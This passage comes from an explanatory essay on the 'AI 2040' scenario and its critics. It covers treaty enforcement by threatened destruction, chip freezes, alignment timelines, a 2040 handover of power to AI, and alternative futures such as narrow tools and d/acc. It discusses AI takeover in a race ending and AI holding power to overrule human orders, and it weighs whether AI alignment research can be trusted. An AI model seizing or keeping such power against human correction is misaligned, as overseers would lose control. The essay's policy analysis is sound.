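Davidson doubts that either country would detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works when nobody attacks, but here a country that caught its rival cheating would have to attack, knowing it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, or the rival would quickly rebuild. China would have particular reason to hesitate, because the destruction would cut its computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

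He suggests letting highly reliable AI carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI control of an act of war years before the scenario says AI can be trusted with nuclear weapons.

His other suggestion is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If the freeze proved a mistake, governments could build more chips later, whereas hardly anyone would agree to destroy chips that were already making them rich. The drawback is that software leaks. If the world's chip supply grew a hundredfold, a secret project that started with 1.5% of it and couldn't get more chips would end up with about 0.015%. Under a freeze, the project would keep its 1.5% and could also steal the improved software. Davidson also accepts that bigger models are probably safer than cleverly redesigned ones, because people can more easily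 read the bigger models' reasoning.

The group's *Additional research for Plan A* lists this alternative among the scenarios worth writing and says it might be easier to enforce. One person who worked on *AI 2040* for months prefers a similar version and thinks tight limits on chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Which version is safer depends mainly on whether a secret project or a sudden collapse is the greater danger, and neither side has good evidence on that.

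### Whether a decade is enough

Kokotajlo thinks a few months is far too little time to solve alignment, and he doubts that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research. He places his hope in AI researchers, because a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion years of human work in one year.

That much work is useful only if it is honest and people can tell whether it is right. The plan is to reach that point in steps, using partly trusted AI to build AI that people can trust more. Nate Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. According to Mowshowitz, Soares thinks the plan's best chance is that it would produce enough alarming evidence for governments to shut development down.

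Other readers doubt that the halt could last. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that millions of AIs as good as the best human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the treaty. The scenario relies on restricting the most dangerous research to prevent this. But the same AIs would also be making advances in every other field, and some of those advances could help build better AI.

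The transfer of power in 2040 worries even people who like the plan. Ngo wants a much slower one, and Mowshowitz says he and the authors would prefer that too. An AI that refuses to help with a coup has to be able to recognise one, so somebody would have to decide beforehand whether a president who ignores a court ruling, or a general who removes that president, is the one attempting it. If they decided badly, the AI making the mistake would also hold the power to correct it. A trial period in which the AI could only delay an order, and a court or legislature could overrule it, would reveal some of these errors while people could still fix them.

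### Good endings that need less agreement

Other writers have described good futures without a grand bargain. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two in *AI Pathways* in 2025, both set in 2035. In one, society builds powerful but controllable tools, such as systems for discovering drugs, and avoids general agents that act on their own. The other follows "d/acc", an approach promoted by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, in which many independent groups concentrate on technologies that favour defence. One of the five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has a similar good ending. In that scenario, "A bright winter", AI progress slows and stays narrower and more decentralised.

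The table compares these approaches with the two AI Futures Project scenarios at the points where the main decisions fall.

| Decision | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2040* | Narrow tools | Defensive technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate its own research | The company lets it | Both governments forbid a rapid version | Developers avoid building such systems | No general limit |
| A rival might cheat | Everyone races | Inspection, backed by the threat of destruction | The cheat gains a more capable AI | Strong defences limit the damage |
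| AI could match the best human experts at everything | Progress speeds up | A halt of about five years | Experts keep using separate tools | Depends on what AI companies do |
| Superintelligence becomes possible | It takes over | People build it once they have solved alignment | People choose not to build it | Defences might not be enough |

The path of narrow tools avoids the hardest problem in *AI 2040*, because nobody has to align a superintelligence or give it nuclear weapons. But it needs nearly as much cooperation, because a company that builds a general agent can sell something its more careful competitors can't. Companies already make a lot of money from agents that do days of work unaided, so a path that in 2025 mostly required developers to hold back would now require them to give up some of their best products.

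Defensive technology requires much less from governments. Buterin's list includes software that can be mathematically proven secure, protection against pandemics, secure food supplies and better ways for the public to find out what is true. He favours these because they would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. He says he has no idea whether AI will be a normal technology or become superintelligent by about 2030. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures are good but doesn't think they would be enough against a superintelligence.

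*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies a similar test to its advice for governments. Each recommendation must be cheap or clearly beneficial even if AI never automates its own research. The recommendations include developing technology to verify agreements, so a government could follow this advice without endorsing Plan A and still have the technology ready if it later wanted a deal.

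Buterin has also proposed that the two sides settle their disagreement by agreeing now on events that should make everyone much more willing to slow down, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic. Both sides could sign, since people who fear superintelligence expect such events and people who think AI is a normal technology don't expect the agreement to be triggered. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and whether anyone would honour it, since AI developers have passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. Congress could solve part of this problem by writing the triggers into law. But AI could still become uncontrollable before unemployment reached 25%, so at least one trigger would have to measure what AI can do inside the companies that build it.
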